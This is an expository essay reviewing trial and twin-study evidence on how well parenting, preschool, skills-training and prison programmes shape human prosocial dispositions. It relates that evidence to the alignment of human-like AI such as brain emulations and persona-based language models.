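# How reliably human prosocial dispositions can be shaped, and whether the methods would work on human-like AI

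## What it means to change a disposition, and how the change is measured

Parents, teachers, clergy, courts and doctors have long tried to make people kinder, more honest and less violent. Since the twentieth century, researchers have also tested some of their methods in controlled trials, which provide estimates of how much a parenting course, a prison therapy or a drug changes behaviour, and for how long. There is no such record for any other kind of mind. Developers of artificial intelligence face a related task, usually called alignment, which is to make an AI system's aims and behaviour accord with human values and the intentions of the people responsible for it.

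How well have the methods worked on people, and would they work on a human-like AI? A human-like AI is one whose motives and reactions resemble a person's because its makers copied a brain, borrowed the brain's design or trained the system on human writing. The resemblance could help, since long experience with people would then apply to the AI. It could also make the AI about as hard to improve as a person, and as likely to lose the improvement.

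### Dispositions and what can pass for them

A prosocial disposition is a lasting tendency to help others, cooperate with them and refrain from harming them, across situations and even when nobody is watching. Antisocial behaviour consists of acts that harm others or violate their rights, such as violence, theft and serious deceit. A person can commit fewer such acts without having acquired a better disposition, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from this difference between behaviour and disposition.

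Psychologists sometimes describe a disposition by two weights, one on a person's own outcomes and one on other people's, and call the pair a social value orientation. Changing the disposition then means changing the weights. *Moral Enhancement*, a simulation of people who can choose their own social preferences, computes each agent's satisfaction by multiplying its own benefit by the first weight and the other party's benefit by the second, then adding the two. An individualist has weights of 1 and 0, a prosocial agent 0.5 and 0.5, and an altruist 0 and 1. A competitive agent puts a negative weight on the other party's benefit.

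Suppose a man finds a wallet containing £50 when nobody is near. Losing the wallet, with its cards and papers, costs the owner the equivalent of £200. The man gives his own gains a weight of 1 and the owner's losses a weight of 0.1, so keeping the wallet is worth 50 − (0.1 × 200) = 30 to him, and he keeps it. If a treatment raises the weight on the owner's losses to 0.3, keeping the wallet is worth 50 − (0.3 × 200) = −10 to him, and he hands it in.

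He might also hand it in because a camera covers the spot and he expects a £60 fine if he keeps it. In that case he is complying under supervision, but his weights haven't changed, and he will keep the next wallet he finds on an empty street. Being watched makes people behave somewhat better. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 effects and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observable and acting prosocially, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Real onlookers had more influence than cues of being watched, such as a picture of eyes. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, argue that people mostly pursue their own interest as long as they can still look fair to others and to themselves. A correlation of 0.14 seems low if people act prosocially mainly to look fair to others.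 The wish to look fair to oneself is harder to test, because an experimenter can't stop people from observing their own behaviour.

A change in circumstances can improve a person's behaviour without changing his disposition. A man with a flat and a wage has less reason to steal than he had on the day he left prison, and potential victims benefit whatever his motives are. But the improvement depends on his situation and may end if he loses the flat or the job. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since years of steady work may also change a person's habits. Lastly, the man may only learn what to say. After a course on honesty, he may tick the box for "I would return a lost wallet" and still keep the next wallet he finds.

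Nobody can read the weights directly. Researchers infer them from behaviour, and so everything depends on what they compare and what they count.

### Trials and effect sizes

*Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that between a third and a half of people released from prison reoffend within two years. Most people who take a prison course could therefore avoid reoffending over that period even if the course had no effect. Comparing them with people who refused the course is little better as a test, because those who signed up may already have decided to change.

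A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to treatment at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in age, criminal record and motivation, and in things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too big to be luck must come from the treatment. Randomisation doesn't prevent bias from more people dropping out of one group than the other, or from assessors knowing who was in which group.

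For outcomes on a scale, researchers report the standardised effect, d, or g, which is d adjusted slightly for small samples. In an invented trial, teachers score 200 children for helpfulness. Those who had lessons average 52 points and those who had none average 50. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the children's scores spread around the average, is 10, so d = (52 − 50) / 10 = 0.2. A randomly chosen child who had lessons will then outscore a randomly chosen child who had none about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the lessons had no effect. With a d of 0.5, the figure is 64%, and with a d of 0.8, it is 71%.

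Studies usually report effects on yes-or-no outcomes as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 40 of 100 untreated men reoffend, their odds are 40/60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.8 means that treatment multiplies those odds by 0.8, to 0.53, or about 35 men in 100. That is five fewer, so the prison has to treat about twenty men to keep one from reoffending. The same ratio makes a smaller absolute difference when the behavior is rare, lowering a 10% rate to roughly 8%.

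Beaudry and colleagues combined 29 randomised trials of psychological treatment in prison and found an odds ratio for reoffending of 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.56 to 0.92. An odds ratio of 0.72 would reduce a 40% reoffending rate to 32%. Excluding the smallest trials, since small trials tend to report larger benefits, changed the odds ratio to 0.87, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.11. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

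### What the measures miss

Trials in prisons rely on **arrest and conviction records** because these do not depend on anyone's opinion of the offender, though they do depend on the police and the courts. Some of the trials that Beaudry and colleagues combined counted a new arrest as failure, while others counted a conviction, a return to prison or a breach of parole. Most offences never appear in any of these records. *Scaling Up From Convictions to Self-Reported Offending* (Theobald, Farrington and colleagues, 2014) compared interviews with criminal records for 506 Pittsburgh boys followed from age 13 to 24. The boys admitted to 22 offences for every conviction, and a boy who reported offending had a 54% chance of being convicted at all, with a higher chance for African-American boys than for white ones. A youth who cut his thefts from twenty to ten could easily have the same record as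 if he had not. Records also omit cruelty and exploitation that are legal.

Self-reports can capture acts the police never saw, provided that people remember them and are willing to disclose them. *Validity of self-reported criminal justice system involvement in substance abusing women* shows that this willingness can vary by offence. Of the women with a violence charge on file, 71% did not mention it, yet the women reported theft charges about as often as the register recorded them. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, add that such questionnaires need realistic standards of comparison (helpful compared with whom?) and that the wish to look good is a particular problem when the subject is altruism. Treatment can increase this bias, because a course on kindness also teaches people which answers a kind person would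 give. It may also have the opposite effect, because someone who has become more honest may admit to more wrongdoing.

**Ratings by other people**, such as teachers or parents, avoid the problem of people describing themselves too favourably. The best example concerns ordinary personality traits in adults. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, tested a three-month smartphone coaching programme on 1,523 people who wanted to change a trait. Those who wanted to increase a trait reported a change of d = 0.52, while their friends, relatives and partners reported 0.35. Those who wanted to reduce one reported −0.58, but the observers' figure of −0.22 was not statistically significant. So other people could see part of the change, and part may have existed only in the participants' self-reports. Ratings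 by others can also be incomplete or biased. A teacher sees a child only at school and often knows which children had the lessons. In a trial of a parenting course, the rater may be the parent who took it.

**Money games** measure choices that cost people money, rather than opinions. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum, say £10, with a stranger who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the stranger can refuse, and then neither gets anything. In the Trust Game, the first player sends money to a second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to send back. In the Public Goods Game, four players pay into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally, so each pound paid in returns 50p to the giver and £1.50 to the other three combined. People usually decide in private, as *Preferences and constraints* describes, which removes much of the pressure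 of being watched.

The games still measure individuals poorly. Binder and colleagues cite studies in which the same people's choices correlated at about 0.6 over six weeks and only 0.36 over 124 days, so scores drift even without any intervention. In their own data, self-reported helping correlated with sharing in the Dictator Game at 0.27. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had people play the games and then asked them for real help, such as carrying boxes or giving to charity. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, one of their forty correlations between what people did in the games and what they did outside them was significant, and none survived correction for the number of comparisons. One reason may be that the games measure manners more than concern for others. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity,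 and Reciprocity in Economic Games* found that politeness predicted giving when real money was at stake, and compassion did not.

### Size, duration and new situations

Whatever the measure, three tests help distinguish a changed disposition from something that only resembles one: how large the effect is, how long it lasts, and whether it holds in situations unlike the one where the change took place.

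Whether a change is large enough depends on its purpose. For a city, five fewer reoffenders in every hundred men released makes a cheap course worthwhile. But the course provides very little assurance about any one of those men, since 35 of them still reoffend. Most human programmes aim to change the average of a group, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular AI system with power needs assurance about that system, which is a much more demanding standard.

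Gains often shrink once a programme ends, and a trial cannot detect this if it takes its last measurement in the final week. Stieger and colleagues still found the changes three months after the coaching stopped, which is encouraging, but three months is a short time for judging whether someone's personality has changed. The prison trials followed people for six months to ten years.

The third test is generalisation, and researchers often skip it. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (Arredulfo, McKeown and Morrison, 2026) found 74 behaviour-analytic studies that taught skills such as sharing and helping, mostly to young children. Nineteen of them checked neither whether the skill lasted nor whether it appeared in new settings. Of the 55 that checked at least one of these, 36 had an experimenter present during the check. A child who shares during such a check may have learned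 to share only when that adult is around. Converted to d, the correlation Bradley and colleagues found for being observed is roughly 0.28, which is larger than the whole effect of the invented helpfulness lessons, so an onlooker alone could make a lesson appear to work.

### Three kinds of human-like AI

A brain emulation would be software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show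 how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and videos of "fly brains" playing computer games soon followed. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a trained network to join a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body, and it walked like a real fly. This is a reason for caution about such videos, because the right behaviour can come from the wrong causes.

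Brain-like AI would use the brain's principles of learning and motivation without copying any individual. Its designers might build in counterparts of the drives that lead children to want approval or to be upset by another child's distress, then let the system learn from experience, so it would need something like an upbringing. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that an AI with a humanlike architecture would be easier to align. That would depend heavily on which drives the designers chose, since spite and the love of dominance are also human.

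Language models that enact human-like characters are already in everyday use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this happens. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, much of it by and about people, and so learns to play many characters, or personas. Post-training then favours and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant whom users meet. On this account, training an assistant means adjusting a character's traits, which is close to what a parent or a therapist attempts. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and leave open whether something other than the character also steers the system's behaviour.

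## How much genes and upbringing explain

Children differ in kindness and aggression long before they enter any programme. Parents who shout a lot tend to have children who fight a lot. This could be because the shouting makes children more aggressive, because parents and children share genes, or because children who fight provoke more shouting. Behavioural geneticists study twins and adopted children to find out how much each explanation accounts for.

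### The twin method

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

The method divides the differences between people into three parts. A is the part due to genes, called the heritability. C is the part due to the shared environment, meaning anything that makes children in the same home alike, such as their parents' rules, income or street. E is the remainder, which includes friends, illnesses, luck, parents treating one child differently from another, and plain errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so the correlations within pairs should be:

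identical twins = A + C

fraternal twins = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so heritability, A, is twice the difference between the two correlations. C is the identical-twin correlation minus A, and E is 1 minus the identical-twin correlation.

In *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems*, Wesseldijk, Bartels and colleagues (2017) applied the method to 17,513 pairs in the Netherlands Twin Register. Mothers of nine- and ten-year-olds answered questions about fighting, stealing and rule-breaking. Their answers about the two twins in a pair correlated at 0.88 for identical twins and 0.66 for fraternal twins. A is then 2 × (0.88 − 0.66) = 0.44, C is 0.88 − 0.44 = 0.44, and E is 0.12. So genes account for 44% of the differences in these behaviors among these Dutch children, but this doesn't mean that genes cause 44% of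 any one child's fighting.

Adoption studies are another way to separate these influences. If adopted children resemble their birth parents, genes or conditions in the womb must be responsible. If they resemble their adoptive parents, or an unrelated child in the same home, upbringing is the likely cause.

### Estimates for antisocial and prosocial behaviour

In 2002 Rhee and Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour. They attributed 41% of the variation to genes, 16% to the shared environment and 43% to everything else. Later estimates of the genetic share are a little higher. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 survey of work on early conduct problems, puts heritability in young people at about 50%, and higher for aggression than for rule-breaking. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage* (2024) also attributes about 50% to genes.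 It attributes about 20% to the shared environment, which is more than for most other behavioural traits. Ferguson's 2010 meta-analysis, described in *Unraveling the Genetic Etiology of Adult Antisocial Behavior*, attributed 56% to genes.

The estimates also depend on people's age and on who answers the questions. In the Dutch study both changed at once:

| Age | Who answered | Identical-twin correlation | Fraternal-twin correlation | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
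|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Mother | 0.88 | 0.66 | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| 13–18 | Each twin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| 19–65 | Each twin | 0.42 | 0.25 | 43% | 0% | 57% |

The percentages come from the researchers' full statistical model and differ slightly from what the simple formula gives. Some of the Dutch drop in the shared environment's share, from a large one at ten to none at sixteen, is probably due to the change of rater. When one mother fills in the form for both twins and is quick to call something a fight, she raises both scores, and the formula counts that as shared environment. The earlier meta-analyses that Wesseldijk and colleagues review show a much smaller decline, from 10–20% in childhood to 10–17% in adolescence and 14% in adulthood. The adult estimate of zero is also uncertain. The simple formula gives 8%, but the researchers dropped the shared environment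 from their model because they could not distinguish its effect statistically from zero.

Heritability shows no steady trend with age. *Research Review*, a reassessment of one theory of antisocial development, reports that heritability was higher in childhood than later in the studies Rhee and Waldman pooled. In the Dutch twins, it barely changed with age.

Researchers have studied prosocial behaviour less. In *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, Hur and Rushton (2007) had mothers rate 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine. Genes accounted for 55% of the variation, and the shared environment had no significant effect. Genes seemed to matter more in the older children, but that trend was not significant. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* summarises other studies based on parents' reports, which put heritability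 at 60–69% at age seven.

The same summary describes an experiment in which seven- to nine-year-olds could make up for somebody else's loss or exclusion. It found no significant influence of genes or of the shared environment. The task captured only a few minutes of behaviour, whereas a parent's report covers months and many places. If a child's behaviour in the task varies a lot from day to day, as adults' choices in money games do, even identical twins will look unlike each other, and the formula will assign nearly all the variation to E. Parents' reports have the opposite weakness, because a mother who thinks of one child as "the kind one" may mark that child up on every question. Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*, found that mothers' ratings of sharing, helping, kindness, social concern and empathic concern were all correlated in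 seven-year-old twins. That could mean children have a general prosocial disposition, or that mothers have a general impression of each child.

### Does the family matter so little?

Many readers of these figures have concluded that ordinary differences between families do little to shape adult character. Families differ widely in strictness, warmth, religion and patience, and if those differences had much lasting effect, unrelated children raised together would be noticeably alike as adults. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (1994) reached a similar conclusion about personality traits that predict delinquency. Adoptive relatives resemble each other little in these traits, so imitation and a common home probably have weak effects. The Dutch data add some support, since conduct problems at age ten correlated at only 0.22 with antisocial problems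 in adulthood, and genes accounted for 96% of that link. If correct, the conclusion would be discouraging for parents and for anyone who hopes to make an AI trustworthy by raising it like a child.

However, percentages of variation make the family's influence look smaller than it is. The effect of a better home in standard deviations is the square root of the percentage. If the shared environment accounts for 16% of the variation, a child whose home is one standard deviation better than average will be √0.16 = 0.4 standard deviations less antisocial, other things being equal. An effect of that size (d = 0.4) would be a good result for many programmes. But "a better home" here means better parents, income, school and neighbourhood all together, and no parenting course provides all of these.

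C also leaves out a good deal of upbringing. If a strict father calms one son and enrages the other, his strictness makes the brothers less alike, and the formula counts it under E. It is hard to say how much of E consists of such effects, because E also includes chance and measurement error. *Do natural experiments have an important future* describes an adoption study by Ge and colleagues, which found that parents and children influenced each other. Harsh parenting by adoptive parents was associated with antisocial behaviour in the adopted child and with drug problems or antisocial personality in the birth parents. The most likely explanation is that the children inherited a difficult temperament and provoked harsher treatment, which then made their behaviour worse. Burt (2022), in *The Genetic, Environmental, and Cultural Forces Influencing Youth Antisocial Behavior*, calls these influences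 tightly intertwined, and a method that sorts them into three separate parts can't fully represent that.

### What heritability leaves open

Heritability describes the differences that exist in one population at one time. It doesn't limit what a new treatment could do. Suppose a programme improved every Dutch child's behaviour, lowering each antisocial score by five points. The correlations between twins would stay at 0.88 and 0.66, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the heritability would still be 44%. Likewise, phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that damages the brain, but a special diet from birth prevents most of the damage.

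Heritability can even rise because conditions have improved. If every child had an equally good home, homes would explain none of the differences between children, and genes would account for a larger share of the differences that remained. High heritability is therefore no reason to give up on treatment, though it is some reason to doubt a treatment that only moves families within the existing range, such as from average strictness to slightly above average.

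The studies cover a narrower range of homes than children actually grow up in. Parents volunteer for a twin register and then have to return questionnaires for years, which the most chaotic households are unlikely to do. Adoption agencies screen the couples who apply. Few of the homes in these samples involve severe neglect, so we can't learn from these estimates how much a terrible home affects a child.

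Critics also dispute the method. The formula assumes that identical twins do not become more alike because people treat them more alike, but they often share friends and spend more time together than fraternal twins do. If half of the gap between 0.88 and 0.66 came from this, heritability would be 22% instead of 44%. *Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, a 2003 commentary on Rhee and Waldman's meta-analysis, argues that such environmental influences confound both twin and adoption studies so badly that the case for genes fails. That seems too strong, because adoption studies do not depend on how identical twins are treated, and they also find that antisocial behaviour in birth parents predicts it in children they did not raise. But Rhee and Waldman found smaller family influences, genetic and environmental combined, in studies comparing parents with adopted-away or adopted children than in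 twin studies, so the existence of a genetic influence is much better established than its size.

### The Bucharest trial

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to bad homes, but thousands of children in Romania were already living in them. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, remains the only randomised trial comparing foster care with institutional care. It studied children from six institutions for abandoned infants, where a few staff looked after many children and had little time to comfort or play with them.

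*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes the design and pools almost twenty years of results. The researchers screened 187 children and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew slips from a hat to assign half of the remaining 136 to foster care and half to care as usual, at an average age of 22 months. Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the team recruited 56 families, gave them regular help from social workers and encouraged them to commit to the child as parents would. The researchers kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study. By age 18 all but 13 of the comparison children had also moved to families, so the trial largely compares an early move to a good foster home with a later move to some other family. The difference between the groups would probably have been larger if the comparison children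 had stayed in institutions.

Foster care reduced psychiatric symptoms overall by about 0.25 standard deviations, and this benefit faded very little up to age 16–18. The largest effect, 0.61, was on a disorder in which a child does not seek or accept comfort from anyone. IQ rose by 0.39 standard deviations. For externalising problems, which include aggression, defiance and rule-breaking, the average effect across all ages was 0.15 and not statistically significant. The effect was close to zero in early childhood and appeared only in adolescence.

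*Effects of institutional rearing and foster care on psychopathology at age 12* reports an average of 2.89 externalising symptoms among children assigned to care as usual, 1.73 among those assigned to foster care and 0.65 among Romanian children who had never lived in an institution. Foster care therefore closed about half the gap (1.16 of 2.24 symptoms). With 55 children in each group, the data are consistent with a benefit of anywhere from 0.11 to 2.22 symptoms, or from almost none of the gap to almost all of it. Caregivers supplied most of the information about symptoms, and foster parents may describe a child more kindly than institutional staff do.

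The trial also came close to measuring disposition directly. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 of the children, at nearly thirteen, for callous-unemotional traits: little guilt, little empathy and limited concern for others. Children who had lived in institutions scored higher than those who never had. Among boys, those assigned to foster care scored lower than those assigned to care as usual. The boys' improvement was linked to how well their caregivers responded when they were distressed, not to the caregivers' general warmth. But the researchers randomised the placement, not the caregivers' responsiveness, so the link may partly reflect boys who are easier to comfort bringing out better responses.

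These traits are among the more heritable ones. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* cites a heritability of 67% at age seven. If the Bucharest result is right, a change of home altered a trait that twin studies attribute mainly to genes.

This result is fragile, though. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, point out that the two randomised groups did not differ significantly in their average scores when boys and girls were counted together. The children in care as usual were 7.2 times more likely to score above a high cut-off, two standard deviations above the mean, but in a sample of 95 probably very few children scored that high. The scores came from parents or other caregivers. Pasalich and colleagues also review a study of Romanian children adopted into English families, in which children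 who had spent longer in institutions did not score significantly higher for these traits. The evidence that foster care reduced aggression and rule-breaking in adolescence is somewhat better than the evidence that it made children more concerned about others.

Staying with the same foster family may also matter. By late adolescence, 37 of 65 children had left their original foster family, and those who stayed averaged 0.25 standard deviations fewer symptoms. Losing a second home could have caused the difference. Families may also have given up on the most difficult children, although the children who later moved had seemed no worse at the start.

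These findings don't contradict the twin estimates, because the Dutch register contains few, if any, homes like a Romanian institution. Severe neglect does lasting damage, and a good family can undo part of it. But the foster parents changed almost everything in a small child's life for years. A parenting course changes a few hours of a family's week, usually in a home that is already far better than an institution, so its effect could be much smaller. Only trials of such courses can show how much smaller.

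## Parenting support, preschool and skills training in childhood

The childhood programmes that change the child's daily life least send a nurse to visit the mother, and the child benefits if she copes better. Preschools take the child out of the home for part of the day. Skills courses teach the child to wait, share and settle quarrels, and mentoring schemes give the child regular time with another adult. Researchers have tested all of these in randomised trials, a few of which followed the children for thirty years or more.

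### Home visits to new mothers

In the Nurse-Family Partnership, a nurse visits a first-time mother from pregnancy until the child turns two. The nurse encourages the mother to look after her health, helps her build support from relatives and friends, and puts her in touch with other services. David Olds and his colleagues developed the programme and first tested it in Elmira, in a semi-rural part of New York State.

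*Long-term effects of nurse home visitation on children's criminal and antisocial behavior* (1998) reports on the Elmira children at age 15. The trial enrolled 400 pregnant women between 1978 and 1980, and the researchers later traced 315 of the children. Nurses made an average of 9 visits during pregnancy and 23 afterwards. Among children whose mothers had been poor and unmarried, the nurse-visited teenagers reported an average of 0.20 arrests, compared with 0.45 in the comparison groups. They also reported an average of 0.09 convictions and probation violations, compared with 0.47.

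The programme had no effect on other behaviour problems, including teachers' reports of disruption in class. That is odd, because a teenager who has become less inclined to harm people should also be easier to teach. *Criminal Legal System Experiences Among Families Receiving Home Visiting Services* also found, oddly, that the nurse-visited group reported being stopped by the police more often.

The benefit first appeared among the children of poor, unmarried mothers, but four years later it appeared among girls. Eckenrode, Campa and Luckey (2000), in *Long-Term Effects of Prenatal and Infancy Nurse Home Visitation*, found that 10% of nurse-visited girls had been arrested by 19, compared with 30% of the other girls. The confidence interval for the reduction in risk runs from 18% to 87%. The visits had few effects on boys, who commit most violent crime. The benefit may be real, but chance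 also produces patterns like this when researchers compare many outcomes in many subgroups.

The early results on child abuse and neglect rest on very few families. *Nurse-led home-visitation programme for first-time mothers in reducing maltreatment* (Robling, Lugg-Widger and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for poor, unmarried teenage mothers in Elmira. By age two, the authorities had verified maltreatment of six of the 32 children in the comparison group (19%) and one of the 22 in the nurse-visited group (4%).

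Robling and colleagues tested the same programme in England on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,618 first-time mothers aged 19 or younger in 2009 and 2010 and offered half of them up to 64 visits. These mothers received about 42 on average, ten more than in Elmira. The researchers used official records to follow the children to about age seven. The odds that social services would class a child as in need of help were almost the same in both groups (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.74 to 1.31). No other measure of maltreatment differed between the groups. The nurse-visited children were slightly more likely to be ready for school at the usual age, with 1.24 times the odds.

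The English trial weakens the usual explanation of the Elmira result on crime, which is that nurse-visited mothers treated their children better from the start. It does not directly contradict the result itself, because it did not measure the children's conduct, and those children have only recently reached the age at which the Elmira teenagers reported fewer arrests.

Two other trials had more encouraging results for behaviour in early childhood. *Effectiveness of nurse-home visiting in improving child and maternal outcomes* (2023) found that the programme did not reduce injuries to children in British Columbia, but that mothers reported fewer behaviour problems in their children at age two. The mothers knew whether a nurse had visited them, which may have influenced their reports. *Core Components of Effective Home Visiting Programmes and Parenting Interventions* describes an Australian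 trial of a different nurse programme, right@home, which recruited 722 pregnant women. At age five, the visited children had fewer externalising problems and better self-control, but researchers had lost touch with about 31% of the families by then.

### Preschool

The Perry Preschool in Ypsilanti, Michigan, is probably the most famous childhood programme. In the 1960s its founders recruited 123 poor black children with low IQ scores and assigned 58 of them to the preschool. Most attended for two years, at ages three and four, for two and a half hours each weekday morning during the school year. A teacher also visited each family weekly for about an hour and a half. By age 40, 36% of the preschool group had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55% of the others.

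The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina enrolled 111 infants in the 1970s, nearly all of them black and poor, and gave about half of them full-day, year-round care until they started school. Each of these children received roughly ten thousand hours of care, compared with about 750 hours of classes at Perry. At 30, the treated group had more education, and 23% had finished a four-year college degree, compared with 6% of the others. But the two groups did not differ significantly in criminal involvement.

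Abecedarian gave children more good care than Perry did, but it did not have a larger effect on crime. This may be because the two programmes taught different things. Perry's teachers worked with parents every week and had children plan their own activities, carry them out and talk about them afterwards. *More or less likely to offend* cites an analysis in which improved social skills and self-control accounted for much of Perry's effect. Differences between the comparison groups may also explain the result. Many of the comparison children in the Abecedarian trial attended other nurseries, and offending was less common where they grew up than in Ypsilanti, so there was less crime to prevent.

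Chance explains the difference between the two trials' results equally well. With about 50 children in each group and 40% of the untreated children offending, a difference must reach about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant, so Abecedarian could have prevented a good deal of crime without the trial detecting it. The Perry difference was 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 36 points by a simple calculation. A true effect of 10 points in both programs would fit both results.

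### Teaching children to get on with others

The Montreal experiment trained boys directly. In the mid-1980s, researchers selected 250 boys whom kindergarten teachers in poor neighbourhoods had identified as disruptive. Over two school years, when the boys were seven to nine, 69 of them practised joining a game, asking for help and controlling their anger in small groups. The groups included well-behaved classmates, which matters because troubled boys grouped only with each other can get worse. Trainers also taught the parents to set clear rules and praise good behaviour.

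*Impact and clinical significance of a preventive intervention for disruptive boys* (Boisjoli, Vitaro and colleagues, 2007) found that about 22% of the trained boys had a criminal record at age 24, compared with 33% of the others. Because so few boys were trained, the confidence interval around that difference just includes zero. *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills and Self-Control Training on Economic and Noneconomic Outcomes* (Algan, Beasley and colleagues, 2022) used tax and other official records to follow the men to age 39. The trained men earned about 20% more per year and received almost 40% less in social benefits. They had also shown more trust and self-control as adolescents. These results are remarkable for a course of a few dozen sessions, but no large trial has yet replicated them.

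Schools can teach similar skills to every pupil, which costs less per child and avoids labelling any child as a problem. *The Impact of Enhancing Students' Social and Emotional Learning* (Durlak, Weissberg and colleagues, 2011) pooled 213 school programmes of this kind. Conduct problems fell by 0.22 standard deviations, and positive social behaviour rose by 0.24.

The newest evidence for teenagers is weaker. Balasooriya Lekamge, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Whole-school Interventions*, combined 28 randomised trials of programmes that changed lessons, the atmosphere of the school and its links with families or the community. The programmes cut the odds of committing online aggression by 37%, of being bullied online by 25% and of smoking regularly by 31%. The other eleven outcomes, including aggression and bullying in person, did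 not change significantly. If the programmes had made pupils kinder, their behaviour in person would probably have improved too. Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues attributed the missing effects to poor delivery and to lessons that did not suit local teenagers. They also rated 25 of the 28 trials as at high risk of bias in how they measured outcomes. The review used results from as near the end of each programme as possible, so it provides little evidence on whether even the online improvements lasted.

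Mentoring involves no curriculum. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) studied a German scheme in which a university student spends one afternoon a week with a primary-school child for a year. They might cook, visit a museum or play football. The researchers offered a mentor to about 200 of some 600 seven- to nine-year-olds from disadvantaged homes. They measured prosociality by combining the children's decisions in sharing games, their trust in other people and their mothers' ratings of the children's helpfulness. Mentored children scored significantly higher, and still did two years after the mentoring ended. The increase was large enough to close much of the gap between disadvantaged and better-off children.

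Of these trials, the German one comes closest to measuring disposition. A youth can improve their arrest record by avoiding the police, but a child has no such incentive to give more to a stranger in a private game. Adults' choices in such games change a lot within months, though combining several measures should make the score more stable. But two years is short compared with the Montreal and Perry follow-ups, and nobody yet knows whether the mentored children will be more considerate adults.

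### Ten years of support

Fast Track began in 1991 on the theory that short programmes fail because aggression has many causes, which appear at different ages. Its researchers screened 9,594 kindergarten children at 55 schools in four parts of the United States (Dodge, Bierman and colleagues, 2015, *Impact of early intervention on psychopathology, crime, and well-being at age 25*). They chose 891 children for the main trial from those whom both teachers and parents rated as most difficult. They assigned schools at random, so that 445 of the children received the programme and 446 did not.

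*The randomized controlled trial Fast Track multilevel intervention for children* (Gorla, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes what the families received. In the first year of school, they attended a two-hour session every week. The children practised social skills while their parents learned to manage behaviour, then parents and children spent half an hour together, and the children had half an hour of tutoring. Sessions became fortnightly in the second year and monthly from the third to the fifth. Staff also visited families at home, and at most sites teachers gave whole classes two or three lessons a week on emotions and friendship. In adolescence the children attended groups on drugs, decision-making and work, and from about 12 to 16 each had an individual plan. Attendance was unusually good in the first year, when 79% of parents and 90% of children who took part came to at least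 half of the sessions. The programme cost about $58,000 per child, according to *Early Intervention for At-Risk Youth Has Benefits Into Adulthood* in Psychiatric News.

The early results supported the theory. *More or less likely to offend* reports that by age 20, members of the treated group were 39% less likely to have been arrested as juveniles and 34% less likely to have been arrested as adults. Even after ten years of help, most of the treated group (59%) had at least one problem at 25 with aggression or rule-breaking, anxiety or depression, or drugs or alcohol, compared with 69% of the control group. The team therefore had to treat about ten children, at a total cost of about $580,000, for one more of them to be free of such problems at that age. Kenneth Dodge, one of the project's leaders, points out that ten years of special education for one child would cost more.

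At age 31 the difference had gone. McCabe, Godwin and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood*, found problems in 44% of the treated group and 43% of the control group. They think the control group caught up because such problems peak in early adulthood and then decline in most people. On that account, Fast Track helped people improve earlier than they otherwise would have, which is still worth something.

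The explanation works less well for crime. The conviction records cover all of adult life, so if the treated group had fewer convictions in its early twenties, the difference should still be visible. Yet 60% of each group had no conviction for violence by 31. The treated group was more likely to have a drug conviction (33%, compared with 26% of the control group), though the most serious criminal records were more common in the control group.

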